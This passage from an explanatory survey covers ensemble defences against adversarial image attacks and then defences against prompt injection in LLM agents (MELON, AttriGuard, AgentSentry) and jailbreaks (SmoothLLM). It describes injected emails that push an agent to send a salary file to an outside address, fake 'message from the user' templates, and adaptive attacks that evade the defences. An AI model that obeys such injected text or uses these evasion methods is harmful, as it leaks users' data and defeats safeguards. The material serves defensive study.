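Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues needed at most 16 seconds to make an altered copy, whereas *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) trained 22 networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Each network made 200 passes through the training pictures, so the full set took 4,400. Memory use and the computation for each query both grow in proportion to the number of networks, although a developer who runs the networks side by side waits only for the slowest.

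Such a small group gives a coarse label change rate. With 22 neighbours, the rate moves in steps of 4.5 percentage points, and there are too few neighbours for the sequential test in the earlier example, which needed 25 agreements in a row to clear an input. ATHENA combines the networks' answers into one instead of measuring this rate. This is harder than raising an alarm, because a majority vote gives the right answer only if enough networks are right, while a single dissenting network is enough to raise an alarm.

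### Training on different versions of the pictures

ATHENA makes its networks differ by training each one on pictures transformed in a different way, such as by rotating, shifting, compressing or removing noise. Meng and colleagues applied each transformation to all the training pictures and trained one network on the result, using 72 transformations for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100. Each network also receives new pictures with its own transformation applied. An adversarial change tuned to particular pixels may lose its effect when the picture is rotated or shifted, and one that still works after rotation may fail after compression.

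They compared several ways of reaching a final answer:

- Picking one network at random, which on average does as well as the average network.
- Majority voting, in which the label that most networks choose wins.
- Majority voting over each network's two most probable labels, in case the right label came second.
- Averaging the networks' outputs and choosing the label with the highest average.

The main test used attacks built against an undefended network trained on the original pictures. Meng and colleagues counted errors only on pictures that this network had classified correctly before the attack. Under one strong version of the saliency map attack on CIFAR-100, a network chosen at random from the 22 was wrong 52.25% of the time. Averaging the outputs of all 22 reduced the error rate to 34.64%, which could not happen if they all failed on the same pictures.

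For comparison, an adversarially trained network was wrong on 50.4% of these pictures. Adversarial training adds attacked pictures with their correct labels to the training set. Across the six attacks on CIFAR-100, the ATHENA groups made the fewest errors except at the strongest settings of four attacks, where the best group came within 2 to 4 percentage points of the leading defence.

Both the variety of transformations and the number of networks mattered. On CIFAR-100, groups with mixed transformations had error rates at least 20% lower than the next best defence. The comparison included groups built only from rotations or only from shifts. The worst of five randomly chosen groups also improved as the groups grew, with its error rate falling from 50% to 26% for one setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

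These were all fixed attacks on a different network, so the results measure how poorly such attacks transfer to ATHENA. In a harder test, the attacker collected answers from the defended system, trained a substitute network to imitate them and attacked the substitute. For changes large enough to be effective, ATHENA with 12 networks reduced transfer from 72.24% to 60.24%, so an attacker without direct access to those networks could still fool them with most of these pictures.

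Meng and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who knew all the networks and the voting rule. One attack picked a network, changed the picture in a single step to fool it, and checked which other networks had also changed their answers. It repeated this until it had fooled enough networks or the total change reached a size limit. When the change was limited to 5% of the picture's length, with both measured as vectors, 7.4% of the attacked pictures fooled the majority vote. At a limit of 27.5%, 71.8% did, and the attacked pictures fooled an average of 18 of the 22 networks.

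They regard the 34 seconds needed to make each of these stronger pictures as a heavy burden on the attacker, since attacking the undefended network is 170 times faster. But by the standard of Nasr and colleagues, a defence isn't shown to be secure even if attacking it takes a day of computation on a cluster. The size of the change to each picture is better evidence for the defence, because people may notice it. However, this attack used crude single steps, and a better search might have needed smaller changes. A second attack targeted the average of the networks. It succeeded more often as the attacker learned about more of them, without making larger changes.

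On MNIST, Meng and colleagues also added Feinman and colleagues' detector, which caught 89.8% of the images built by the step-by-step attack. The attack accounted for the vote but not the detector, so the experiment didn't test the combined system against an attacker who knew all its parts.

### Training networks to differ in their wrong answers

ATHENA trains its networks one by one and relies on the transformations to make them different. Another approach trains the networks together and directly rewards differences between them. It can't reward every kind of difference, because all the networks should still label a bus "bus".

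In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained networks to agree on the correct label but differ in the probabilities they give the other labels. Suppose two networks both give "bus" a probability of 0.7, but one gives the remaining 0.3 to "truck" and the other gives it to "crocodile". An attack that lowers the score for "bus" until the runner-up wins will tend to produce "truck" in one network and "crocodile" in the other. If both had the same runner-up, the attack would more easily give both the same wrong label.

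They called their method adaptive diversity promoting. Besides accuracy, training rewards the quantity

α H(F) + β log(ED),

as *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sets it out. F is the prediction of the whole group, which averages its members' probabilities, and H is its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. ED measures how much the members differ in their probabilities for the wrong labels, and α and β set the weight of each part. In the bus example, the average gives 0.7 to "bus" and 0.15 to each of the other labels, so H is 0.82. If both networks had given the whole 0.3 to "truck", H would be 0.61. The logarithm falls without limit as ED approaches zero, so training strongly discourages members from becoming identical.

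Pang and colleagues reported that the method made groups of networks more robust and could be combined with adversarial training. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they tested it against the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and other attacks that use the networks' weights, but not against an attacker who trains a substitute by querying the system. The reasoning also has a gap, because training shapes the runner-up labels on pictures in the training set, while an attacker can search for a changed picture that every member gives the same wrong label. Adaptive attackers later defeated the method.

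Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) targeted shared weaknesses more directly, using training that pushed the ensemble members' gradients toward opposite directions. A network's gradient on a picture is the direction of change that increases its error fastest, like the direction of the weights in a linear model. If two networks' gradients point in opposite directions, a small step that harms one should help the other. This holds only close to the original picture, because the gradients change as the picture does.

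According to Meng and colleagues, the computation needed for joint training grows with the cube of the number of networks, so doubling a group from three networks to six would take eight times as much computation.

Models can also differ in numerical precision, which is how finely a computer distinguishes the numbers in a network. A two-bit weight can take only 4 values, while an eight-bit weight can take 256. EMPIR (2020) combines networks of different precision. A low-precision network is somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures, but it needs less memory and computation, and rounding may remove the effect of a small adversarial change. EMPIR's developers reported that the combination resisted attacks better than a single full-precision network.

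Rounding makes that result hard to judge. A rounded number stays constant under small changes and then jumps, so its gradient gives an attacker's search little guidance. A defence can therefore look strong because of gradient masking, which makes adversarial inputs harder to find without removing them. Adaptive attackers later defeated EMPIR too.

### Reading answers from several layers

A developer can avoid most of the computation needed for retraining if different layers of one network fail on different inputs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tested this with a large image network trained on CIFAR-10. They left the network unchanged and trained a linear classifier on each layer's output, so that every layer could give its own label. They then attacked the network's final answer.

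The attack affected the accuracy of most layers only slightly. When the whole network labelled a photograph of a dog "car", the classifiers on earlier layers still labelled it "dog", and the probability of "car" rose only in the last few layers. Similarly, an attack on an early layer had little effect on the middle and late layers, and an attack on a middle layer had little effect on the early and late ones.

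Fort and Lakshminarayanan point out that a developer could use disagreement between layers as a warning sign or combine the layers to recover the right label. They chose the second option, which is harder. In their experiment with separate layers, each attack targeted one layer, so the results don't show how the layers behave when an attacker targets all of them together.

#### Several resolutions and a rule against outliers

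Fort and Lakshminarayanan's system makes versions of each picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges them to the same size and stacks them. It also adds noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour to each version. The network learns to classify the whole stack. They took the idea from the small, constant movements of the eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of the same object.

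The last part, CrossMax, is a rule for combining the scores of several members, which can be layers of one network or separate networks. With plain averaging, an attacker can raise one member's score for a wrong label enough to outweigh all the others. CrossMax limits this in three steps. First, it subtracts each member's highest score from all of that member's scores. Then, for each label, it finds the highest of the members' new scores and subtracts it from all of them. Finally, it takes the median score for each label, or the third highest when the members are layers of one network.

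The following made-up scores show how this works for three networks, one of which an attacker has fooled.

| | Bus | Crocodile | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled network, original scores | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Network B, original scores | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Network C, original scores | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Average of the original scores | 4.3 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Fooled network, after both subtractions | −18 | 0 | −17 |
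| Network B, after both subtractions | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Network C, after both subtractions | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Median after both subtractions | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The average gives "crocodile", while CrossMax gives "bus". If the attacker raised the fooled network's score for "crocodile" from 20 to 200, the median scores would stay the same. To change the answer, the attacker has to fool at least one more network.

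Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested ten separately trained networks against an attack that could change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. Accuracy depended heavily on the details of the rule. Together, the networks kept 4% accuracy with the median alone, 22% with both subtractions and 0% with the subtractions in reverse order.

#### The claimed accuracy

For their main results, the developers used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, in a version meant for defences that use randomness. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8. None of the networks in the table had undergone adversarial training.

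| Design | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| Several resolutions, layers combined | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
| Three late stages of one training run, combined | 91.06% | 67.97% | 66.63% | 47.66% |
| Three training runs, each with its layers combined | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |

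With a little adversarial training added, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's largest design scored 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier defences in the public ranking they used scored 73.71% and 42.67%, both with adversarial training. However, their CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 photographs, so the 78.13% score (100 correct answers) has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, which is more than the claimed lead.

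The gain in the third row is hard to explain by independence, because that row combines three versions of one network saved after its last three passes through the training pictures. These versions should share nearly all their weaknesses, yet combining them raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 41.44% to 67.97%, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan found somewhat surprising. Three separate training runs with their layers combined did only slightly better, and on CIFAR-100 the difference was half a percentage point.

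If separate training contributes so little, the combining rule may have made adversarial inputs harder for the attack to find without removing them, an effect called gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports severe gradient masking and an adaptive attack that reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 11%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had thought such masking very unlikely.

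The design takes little computation, because all the resolutions and layers need only one run through one network, or three in the three-run version. But the layer results don't establish that the layers of one network can replace separately trained neighbours, because those results depend on an attack that couldn't search the defended system effectively.

### Switching among equally good models

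An operator can deploy one model and keep the others in reserve instead of having all the neighbours vote at once. If monitoring, an audit or a complaint reveals an attack, the operator switches to a model that behaves differently on the attacked inputs. The operator can also rotate among the models before anyone has noticed an attack, so that an input built for one model may reach a different one. Hsu and colleagues call this protection reactive robustness. Random rotation gives limited protection because an attacker can target the models' average behaviour.

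The reserve models come from the Rashomon set, a set of models with nearly equal accuracy. By the inequality given earlier, two models' error rates on the attacked inputs can differ by no more than the rate at which the models disagree on those inputs. Switching models can therefore reduce errors only if the new model disagrees with the old one on some of the attacked inputs.

For linear models, Hsu and colleagues derive how much a neighbour suffers. Suppose every list of weights has length 1, and training measures the error on each input as e raised to minus the margin. An attack of length η on the best model ŵ then multiplies the total error of a neighbour w by

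exp(η cos(w, ŵ)).

For η = 2, the error of a neighbour pointing in the same direction grows 7.4 times, compared with 2.7 times at 60 degrees and no growth at 90 degrees. The operator doesn't need to know how the attack works, but the set must contain a model that points in a sufficiently different direction.

#### Experiments with trees and images

The main experiments used small decision trees, which classify a person using the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. The tasks included predicting who would default on a loan and who would be arrested again within two years. For trees this small, an algorithm can list the whole Rashomon set, which contained about 100,000 to 1.5 million trees, depending on the data. Hsu and colleagues created adversarial inputs against the best tree and ran them through all the others.

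Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on ordinary data generally resisted the attack better. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four. On the other two, some trees that always agreed with the best tree on ordinary data still did well under attack, so disagreement on ordinary data is only a rough guide to disagreement on attacked data.

The most robust trees were also those that disagreed most with the deployed tree on ordinary people, and in a detector each such disagreement would be a false alarm. Tasks with high error rates allow many false alarms, since two trees that each misclassify 30% of people can disagree about as many as 60%.

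Hsu and colleagues also tested ten image classifiers on photographs of animals. The classifiers shared one large pretrained network but reached their answers through different learned concepts. The attack took ten small steps and could change each colour value by at most 8. Accuracy was 97.27% on ordinary photographs. On attacked photographs, it fell to 43.95% for the targeted classifier and 61.68% for the other nine, so switching to another classifier recovered 17.73 percentage points.

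The other classifiers still lost 35.6 points of accuracy, two-thirds of what the attacked one lost, although the developers describe this as poor transfer. An operator who switched to one of them would still get wrong answers on more than a third of the attacked photographs, down from more than half.

By the inequality, the classifiers must have disagreed on at least 17.73% of attacked photographs on average. The rate could be much higher, because two classifiers can both be wrong in different ways. On ordinary photographs, two classifiers with this accuracy can disagree on at most about 5.5%. These figures are limits rather than measured alarm rates, but they are more compatible with a useful detector than the results for the trees are.

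Some other results assume that the operator can find the best replacement. In tests with small neural networks, Hsu and colleagues report the accuracy of whichever model in a pool did best on the attacked inputs. On one small dataset, a pool of just two models greatly improved this accuracy. But an operator needs correct labels for some attacked inputs before choosing a model, so the benefit comes only after someone has noticed and examined the attack.

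An attacker may also obtain several of the models and attack them together. Hsu and colleagues tried this with up to ten trees, which they chose to be as different as possible. Their attack searched exhaustively for inputs that every chosen tree would get wrong. As they added trees, such inputs became harder to find, and the trees' accuracy under attack rose. The search took exponential time, and they knew of no efficient alternative for trees. Neural networks are easier to attack together because an attacker can follow their average gradient, as one of the attacks on ATHENA did.

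#### What published models reveal

A diverse set of models also carries more information about the data behind it. Hsu and colleagues consider an organisation that publishes m models, chosen at random from a set of N. For a given input, let p be the true probability of a "yes" in the training data, μ the average prediction of all N models and σ² the variance of their predictions. Someone who averages the published models will on average miss p by no more than

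√((p − μ)² + σ²(N − m) / ((N − 1)m)).

The second term shrinks as the organisation publishes more models. If there are 1,000 models, publishing ten reduces the term to about a tenth of its value when only one is published. It reaches zero only when the organisation publishes all N models, which leaves just the error of the whole set, p − μ. Seeing several models helps more when the models differ more.

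Hsu and colleagues trained decision trees on 100 records and used a published attack to reconstruct the records from up to 200 trees. Reconstruction was more accurate when the released trees differed widely than when they were close to the best one. The groups of trees that protected best against manipulated inputs also tended to reveal more of the training data.

This doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell whether a particular person was in the data. Changing a few records hardly changes the Rashomon set, so the whole set reveals little about any one record. In the tests with small neural networks, the risk of identifying people in the data rose only sometimes with the number of models.

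Hsu and colleagues suggest that organisations keep a diverse set of models for their own use and publish only a few representative ones. This also denies attackers ready-made targets. But an operator who relies on keeping the other models secret for security has to assume that they won't leak and that nobody can imitate them by querying the system.

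## Developers' experiments with repeated runs of language models and agents

Several recent defences for agents run the language model twice and change its input the second time. A developer can do this even if she can reach the model only through its provider's servers, where she can't alter its weights, inspect its layers or train a second copy.

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as programs that search a mailbox, send a message or transfer money. At each step the model reads everything that has happened so far and proposes one or more tool calls, each with a tool's name and details such as a recipient. The surrounding software carries out the calls and adds the results to what the model reads next.

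Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise today's five emails in an inbox like the one described earlier. One email tells the agent to send a file of staff salaries to an outside address first, and the agent proposes to do so. Either the user's request or the emails could have led to this proposal. The developer can remove one of the two, repeat the step and see whether the agent still proposes to send the file.

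### Hiding the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, take away the user's request. They argue that once an injected instruction has taken over an agent, the next action depends almost entirely on the outside text:

P(action | request, earlier actions, outside text) ≈ P(action | outside text).

For an ordinary action, the probability on the left is much higher than the one on the right, because an agent given five emails and no request has little reason to take any particular action.

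MELON checks each step before the software carries it out. In the inbox example, the check goes like this:

1. In the original run, the model reads the user's request and the emails, and proposes to send the file.
2. In the masked run, the same model reads the same emails, but a neutral task replaces the request. The task is to summarise the contents of a file and, if they include any instructions, to follow those first. MELON also removes the agent's earlier actions and joins everything the tools have returned into one text.
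3. MELON stores the tool calls that the masked run proposes. Here there is one, which would send the file.
4. A separate model turns each tool call into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. MELON computes the cosine of the angle between the embedding of the original call and that of each stored call. Identical calls score 1.
5. If any score is above 0.8, MELON stops the agent.

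Both runs propose an email to the same outside address, so MELON flags an attack and the file isn't sent. MELON compares only the recipients of emails, so a different subject line doesn't prevent a match. For payments, it compares only the recipient and the amount.

The neutral task makes the model more likely to follow a hidden instruction, which makes the instruction easier to detect. This does no harm because MELON records the masked run's tool calls without executing them. A simpler detector could raise an alarm whenever the masked run proposes any tool call. Zhu and colleagues decided against this because many injected instructions fail to divert the original run, and the user would then lose a summary that the attack had not affected.

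MELON's developers tested parts of its design with GPT-4o and their most successful attack, which succeeds in 51.03% of cases without a defence and 0.95% with MELON. Without the store of earlier calls, 1.75% of attacks succeeded. The store matters because the original run may write the summary first and send the file two steps later, while the masked run has nothing else to do and sends it at once. When MELON deleted the request without substituting a neutral task, 2.70% of attacks succeeded. Comparing the model's whole response instead of only its tool calls weakened the defence most. The two runs used different words around the same call, so they looked different, and 17.33% of attacks succeeded.

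### Weakening the outside text

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, do the reverse. They keep the user's request and weaken the emails. An auxiliary language model rewrites whatever the tools return, in up to three ways:

- It turns structures that look like code into ordinary sentences, since models tend to treat such structures as something to execute.
- It turns commands into reports. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
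- It removes reasons and preconditions that make an action look necessary.

The main experiments used only the first two. The agent then repeats the step with the original request, a record of its earlier actions and the rewritten emails. The record keeps the two runs aligned. If the second run started from scratch, it might open the emails in another order or look up a contact first, and these harmless differences would accumulate until the comparison was useless.

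In the inbox example, the rewritten email contains at most a statement that someone wants a file sent. The user asked only for a summary, so in the second run the agent doesn't propose emailing the file. AttriGuard blocks the call, returns an empty result with a warning, and lets the agent continue the summary.

AttriGuard uses up to three checks to decide whether an action has recurred in the second run. If the second run proposes no call to the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the action. If it proposes a call to that tool with the same details, AttriGuard allows the action. If the details differ, AttriGuard gives another language model the user's request and both versions of the call, and that model judges whether the original call still fits. For example, it should allow a saved note with slightly different wording but reject an email to a new recipient.

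He and colleagues define the quantity that this procedure approximates. Let p(c) be the probability that the agent proposes the call c after reading the outside text as it stands, and p₀(c) the probability after reading it with its commanding influence removed. The control effect of the outside text on c is

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c).

If the agent proposes to send the file in 80% of runs with the original emails and in 2% with the weakened ones, the control effect is ln(0.80/0.02), or about 3.7. The effect is close to zero for an action that the user's request already supports. Providers generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the agent once with the weakened emails and checks whether it proposes the call again.

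Having the agent always work from the rewritten emails, without the comparison, would take less computation. When He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-mini, no attack succeeded. But rewriting obscures details that the agent needs, so it completed only 61.76% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.59% under AttriGuard.

### Why agreement warns in one system and disagreement in the other

| | MELON | AttriGuard |
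|---|---|---|
| Removed from the second run | The user's request | The commanding force of the outside text |
| What can still drive an action | The outside text | The user's request |
| Sending the salary file | Recurs | Disappears |
| An action the user asked for | Disappears | Recurs |
| Warning sign | Agreement | Disagreement |

An action that recurs in the second run must come from whatever input the developer kept. MELON keeps only the emails, so a recurring action came from them. AttriGuard keeps the user's request, so a recurring action is supported by that request, and one that disappears depended on a command in the email. Only MELON treats agreement between the runs as the warning, since AttriGuard and the altered and retrained image classifiers described earlier all use disagreement.

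Random variation between runs causes different errors depending on whether a defence flags matches or mismatches. If the second run happens to do something irrelevant, MELON misses the attack because no action matches, whereas AttriGuard blocks a legitimate action because it does not recur.

MELON flags an attack when the runs agree, so an attacker has to make them differ, for instance with an instruction that takes effect only when the user's request is visible. AttriGuard flags differences instead, so the attacker has to make the runs agree by passing the action off as part of what the user wanted.

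### Four runs instead of two

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two changes. It can run each step under four conditions, with the user's request either kept or replaced by a probe, and the outside text either left as received or cleaned. In the inbox example, the outcomes would be as follows.

| | Emails as received | Emails after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Proposes to send the file | Writes the summary |
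| Probe | Reports the instruction and proposes to send the file | Reports nothing |

The comparison along the top row resembles AttriGuard's. The request stays the same, and the proposal to send the file disappears when the emails change. The bottom row tests whether the emails contained a command and whether cleaning removed it. AgentSentry scores each row as the share of runs that propose the action before cleaning minus the share that propose it afterwards. With one run per condition, as in the experiments, both scores here are 1. AgentSentry raises an immediate alarm when both scores are above zero.

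AgentSentry uses the probe to ask the model whether any of the outside text is meant to control the agent, and to have it quote those passages word for word. A program then cuts them and leaves the rest of the email unchanged. If the model quotes nothing, the cleaned emails are identical to the originals, so the two columns can't differ and AgentSentry can't raise an alarm. The defence therefore depends on the model recognising a command when told to look for one. On a set of office tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that no attacks succeeded with the full probe, but about 20% did with vaguer probes, close to the rate with no cleaning.

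An injected instruction may not take effect immediately. The agent might look up a contact and create a calendar entry, both of which the user wanted, before it turns to the file. To detect such delayed attacks, AgentSentry tracks the scores over three successive steps and checks for a shift from actions that depend on the user to commands from outside. It also stores commands that earlier probes uncovered and raises an alarm if the agent later proposes to carry one out.

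After an alarm, AgentSentry continues from the cleaned emails, so the user still gets a summary. A version that stopped at each alarm blocked just as many attacks on the office tasks, but the agent completed only 55.36% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 92.32% with the full system.

### Attack success, useful work and cost

All three teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and messaging software. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and plants the attacker's text in something the agent will read. For every result in the next table, that text follows a fixed template, such as one that presents it as an important message from the user to the model. Attack success is an average over three or four templates.

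| Defence and model | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, defended | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% | 80.41% | 68.04% |
| MELON, o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% | 57.73% | 50.52% |
| MELON, Llama 3.3 70B | 28.50% | 1.27% | 74.88% | 63.92% |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.89% | 0% | 57.61% | 67.39% |
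| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.48% | 0% | 59.78% | 54.35% |
| AgentSentry, GPT-4o | 26.17% | 0% | 78.35% | 76.29% |
| AgentSentry, GPT-3.5-turbo | 38.93% | 0% | 72.16% | 75.26% |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.22% | 0% | 85.57% | 80.41% |

The rows for different defences aren't directly comparable. Without any defence, Llama 3.3 completed 74.88% of ordinary tasks in one team's set-up and 59.78% in another's. The teams also used different sets of attacks, with 629 cases for MELON, 882 for AttriGuard and 949 for AgentSentry. The newest model in the table dates from September 2025.

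MELON reduces the agent's useful work the most. With MELON, the GPT-4o agent completed 12 fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks than without a defence. When attacked with the fake message from the user, it completed 32.91% of tasks, down from 54.05% without a defence, because MELON ends the task when it raises an alarm. A variant that repeats the user's request after every tool result raised completion of ordinary tasks to 76.29% and let through 0.32% of attacks on average.

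AttriGuard's perfect score may partly reflect its rewriting instructions, in which He and colleagues tell the auxiliary model to delete any content that presents itself as a message to the AI assistant. The two most successful attacks in their test, the fake message from the user and a version that also lists the available tools, both open this way. The defence therefore had a rule that fitted the attacks in the test, although it was meant not to depend on particular wordings. With only the first kind of rewriting, which has no such rule, 12.17% of the attacks that list the tools succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini.

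On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, AttriGuard reduced average attack success from 87.94% to 40.44% with GPT-4.1-mini and from 86.13% to 51.63% with Qwen3-32B. He and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to cases where the user's own instruction asks for the sensitive action, which a defence against injection should allow. They don't count these cases, so it is unclear how many of the remaining successes were real failures of the defence.

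Zhang and colleagues reran AttriGuard and MELON, the two rivals to AgentSentry, on the three models they had chosen. AttriGuard now let through between 1.54% and 7.26% of attacks and intervened on 21% to 26% of ordinary tasks. MELON let through at most 1.90% of attacks and intervened on 14% to 24% of ordinary tasks, while AgentSentry intervened on 2% to 5%. Developers have little incentive to tune their competitors' systems, and the test included kinds of attack that He and colleagues had deliberately left out. Even so, the gap between 0% and 7.26% for AttriGuard shows how much a developer's own result can depend on the choice of models and cases.

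The extra runs also take time and money. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, though its two runs can happen in parallel. AttriGuard raised the average time per task from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama 3.3. AgentSentry took 38 seconds instead of 17 on ordinary tasks and used two and a half times as many tokens. It compares four conditions without quadrupling the computation, because it reuses the agent's live proposal as one of the runs and skips the cleaned runs when there is nothing to clean.

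#### Attacks that only change the words

An email can do harm without triggering a tool call, for example by telling the agent to write in its summary that an invoice is urgent, so that the user pays it. MELON compares only tool calls, so in such cases it has no calls to match. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed, and 48 were of this kind. In ten others, the masked run fetched information that the original run already had, so the two runs made different calls. The remaining eight involved invented information or tools that don't exist.

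He and colleagues put such attacks outside AttriGuard's scope and removed them from their AgentDojo test. AgentSentry can handle some of them because it cleans the text itself. In one travel-planning case, a hotel review contained an instruction to recommend a particular hotel. The undefended agent planned the trip correctly but opened its answer with the recommendation. AgentSentry removed the instruction from the review but kept the prices and ratings, and the agent then gave the correct plan without the recommendation.

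### When outside text should decide the next step

The user has told the agent to handle the accountant's requests, so if the accountant emails to ask for the salary file, the agent should send it.

MELON would stop the agent from sending the file, because the masked run also follows the instruction in the email and makes the same call as the original run. With GPT-4o, MELON raised nine false alarms on 97 ordinary tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that in all nine, the user had explicitly let outside text direct the agent. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill named the account to pay. In another, the user asked it to work through a to-do list on a web page.

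Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real security risks, since anyone who can edit the bill or the list controls the agent. They are right, but paying bills is one of the things people want agents to do. The match shows that the outside text is enough to produce the action, but not whether the user authorised it.

AttriGuard tends to err the other way. The user's request already tells the agent to act on the email, and the weakened email still states what the accountant wants, so the agent takes the same action again and AttriGuard allows it. AttriGuard would also allow the action if an attacker had forged the email. For this reason, He and colleagues exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text fully determine the action. They keep tasks with partial delegation, such as emailing Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. An attack that makes the agent write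 to Carol still needs its own command, and weakening the page should expose the attack.

Most of AttriGuard's false alarms arise instead because rewriting can change evidence that a legitimate action depends on, and AttriGuard tests every action in a long task separately. If each of 18 tool calls has a 99% chance of recurring, the agent completes all of them without a block only 83% of the time. Some AgentDojo travel tasks need up to 18 calls, and Llama 3.3 completed roughly 20% fewer of the travel tasks with AttriGuard on. He and colleagues suggest that an operator could ask the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it. That would also suit the accountant's email, provided the questions are rare enough that people still read them.

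AgentSentry removes only passages that the probe has quoted as commands, and only when the comparisons support removing them. These limits account for much of its low false-alarm rate. In one test, the normal version intervened on 6 of 36 harmless tasks (17%), while a version that cleaned the text whenever the probe found a command intervened on 21. The 17% rate is still well above the 2% to 5% on AgentDojo. The harmless tasks in this test closely resembled the attacks, as an accountant's genuine request resembles a forged one.

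### The developers' own adaptive tests

Zhu and colleagues didn't test MELON against an attacker who knows how it works. They offer a mathematical bound instead. Suppose MELON repeats the masked run with n different neutral tasks, averages the similarity scores and raises an alarm when the average exceeds θ. If the expected score for an attack is μ, with μ above θ, the chance of missing it is at most

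exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.03%. It requires the 100 scores to be independent, but the same model reads the same emails in every run. It also treats μ as fixed, but the attacker influences μ by writing the email. If the attacker pushes μ below θ, more runs make a miss more likely, as also happens with extra altered copies of an image classifier. The experiments used a version with a single neutral task, so the bound does not apply to their results.

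AttriGuard's developers ran an adaptive attack adapted from one by Nasr and colleagues. A language model with a description of the defence writes an injected text, the attack program tries it on the defended agent, and the language model then improves the text based on which calls AttriGuard blocked. With up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases, the attack succeeded in 4 cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 on Llama 3.3. Against MELON on Gemini, the same procedure succeeded in 50 of the 61. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes against AttriGuard.

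This is much stronger evidence than the fixed attacks provide, but it has two limitations. He and colleagues turned on the third kind of rewriting for this test but not for the main experiments, so the low attack rate and the task-completion rates in the table come from different settings. Four successes in 61 are also compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 16%.

The successful attacks all aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacking model gradually removed every command from its text, leaving only a hint that more information was available there. An agent that is gathering information may well follow such a hint without being told to, so the visit recurs in the weakened run. Sending a salary file is much harder to disguise as part of summarising emails.

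Zhang and colleagues built 36 attacks aimed at particular parts of AgentSentry. Some spread an instruction over several documents, and others tried to hide it from the probe. Only 19 of the 36 worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. In the two that got through, the attacker had planted a false recipient as a plain fact. In the inbox example, a user might ask the agent to send the summary to her manager, and an attacker's email might mention a false new address for the manager. The email contains no command for the probe to quote, so the false address remains in the cleaned emails. With so few cases, the true success rate of attacks that work on an undefended agent could be anywhere from 1% to 33%. The attacks were also a fixed set, without the repeated search used against AttriGuard.

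A more serious weakness is that a comparison at a single step can miss an instruction that influenced the agent many steps earlier. A separate test used 96 longer tasks in which attacks were delayed by up to 24 steps, passed through the agent's stored memory or arrived in fragments. 11 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 against AttriGuard. AgentSentry also intervened on 9 of 96 matching harmless tasks. Attackers outside these teams have since tested several such defences more severely.

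### Chat models that answer more than once

With a chat model, the attacker is often the user, so there is no outside text to weaken. The attacker usually writes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Because the whole prompt may be hostile, a developer can't just remove the untrusted part, but can make small changes throughout the prompt or have the model answer several times.

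Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed SmoothLLM, an early example, in 2023. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and collects the model's answers. If most of the answers are refusals, the user gets a refusal. SmoothLLM was designed to stop jailbreaks that end in a string of machine-generated gibberish, which tend to fail when a few characters in the string change. The model can usually still answer an ordinary question that contains a few typing errors.

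The vote works well when the attack is fragile. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of surviving the random changes to each copy. With ten copies, the chance that the model complies on more than half of them is about 0.6%. Multiplying probabilities is justified here because each copy is changed independently. But if the attack has an 80% chance of surviving in each copy, the chance that it gets a majority rises to 97%. A jailbreak in ordinary persuasive English, such as a story that makes a dangerous request sound like research, doesn't depend on exact characters and may survive nearly every change.

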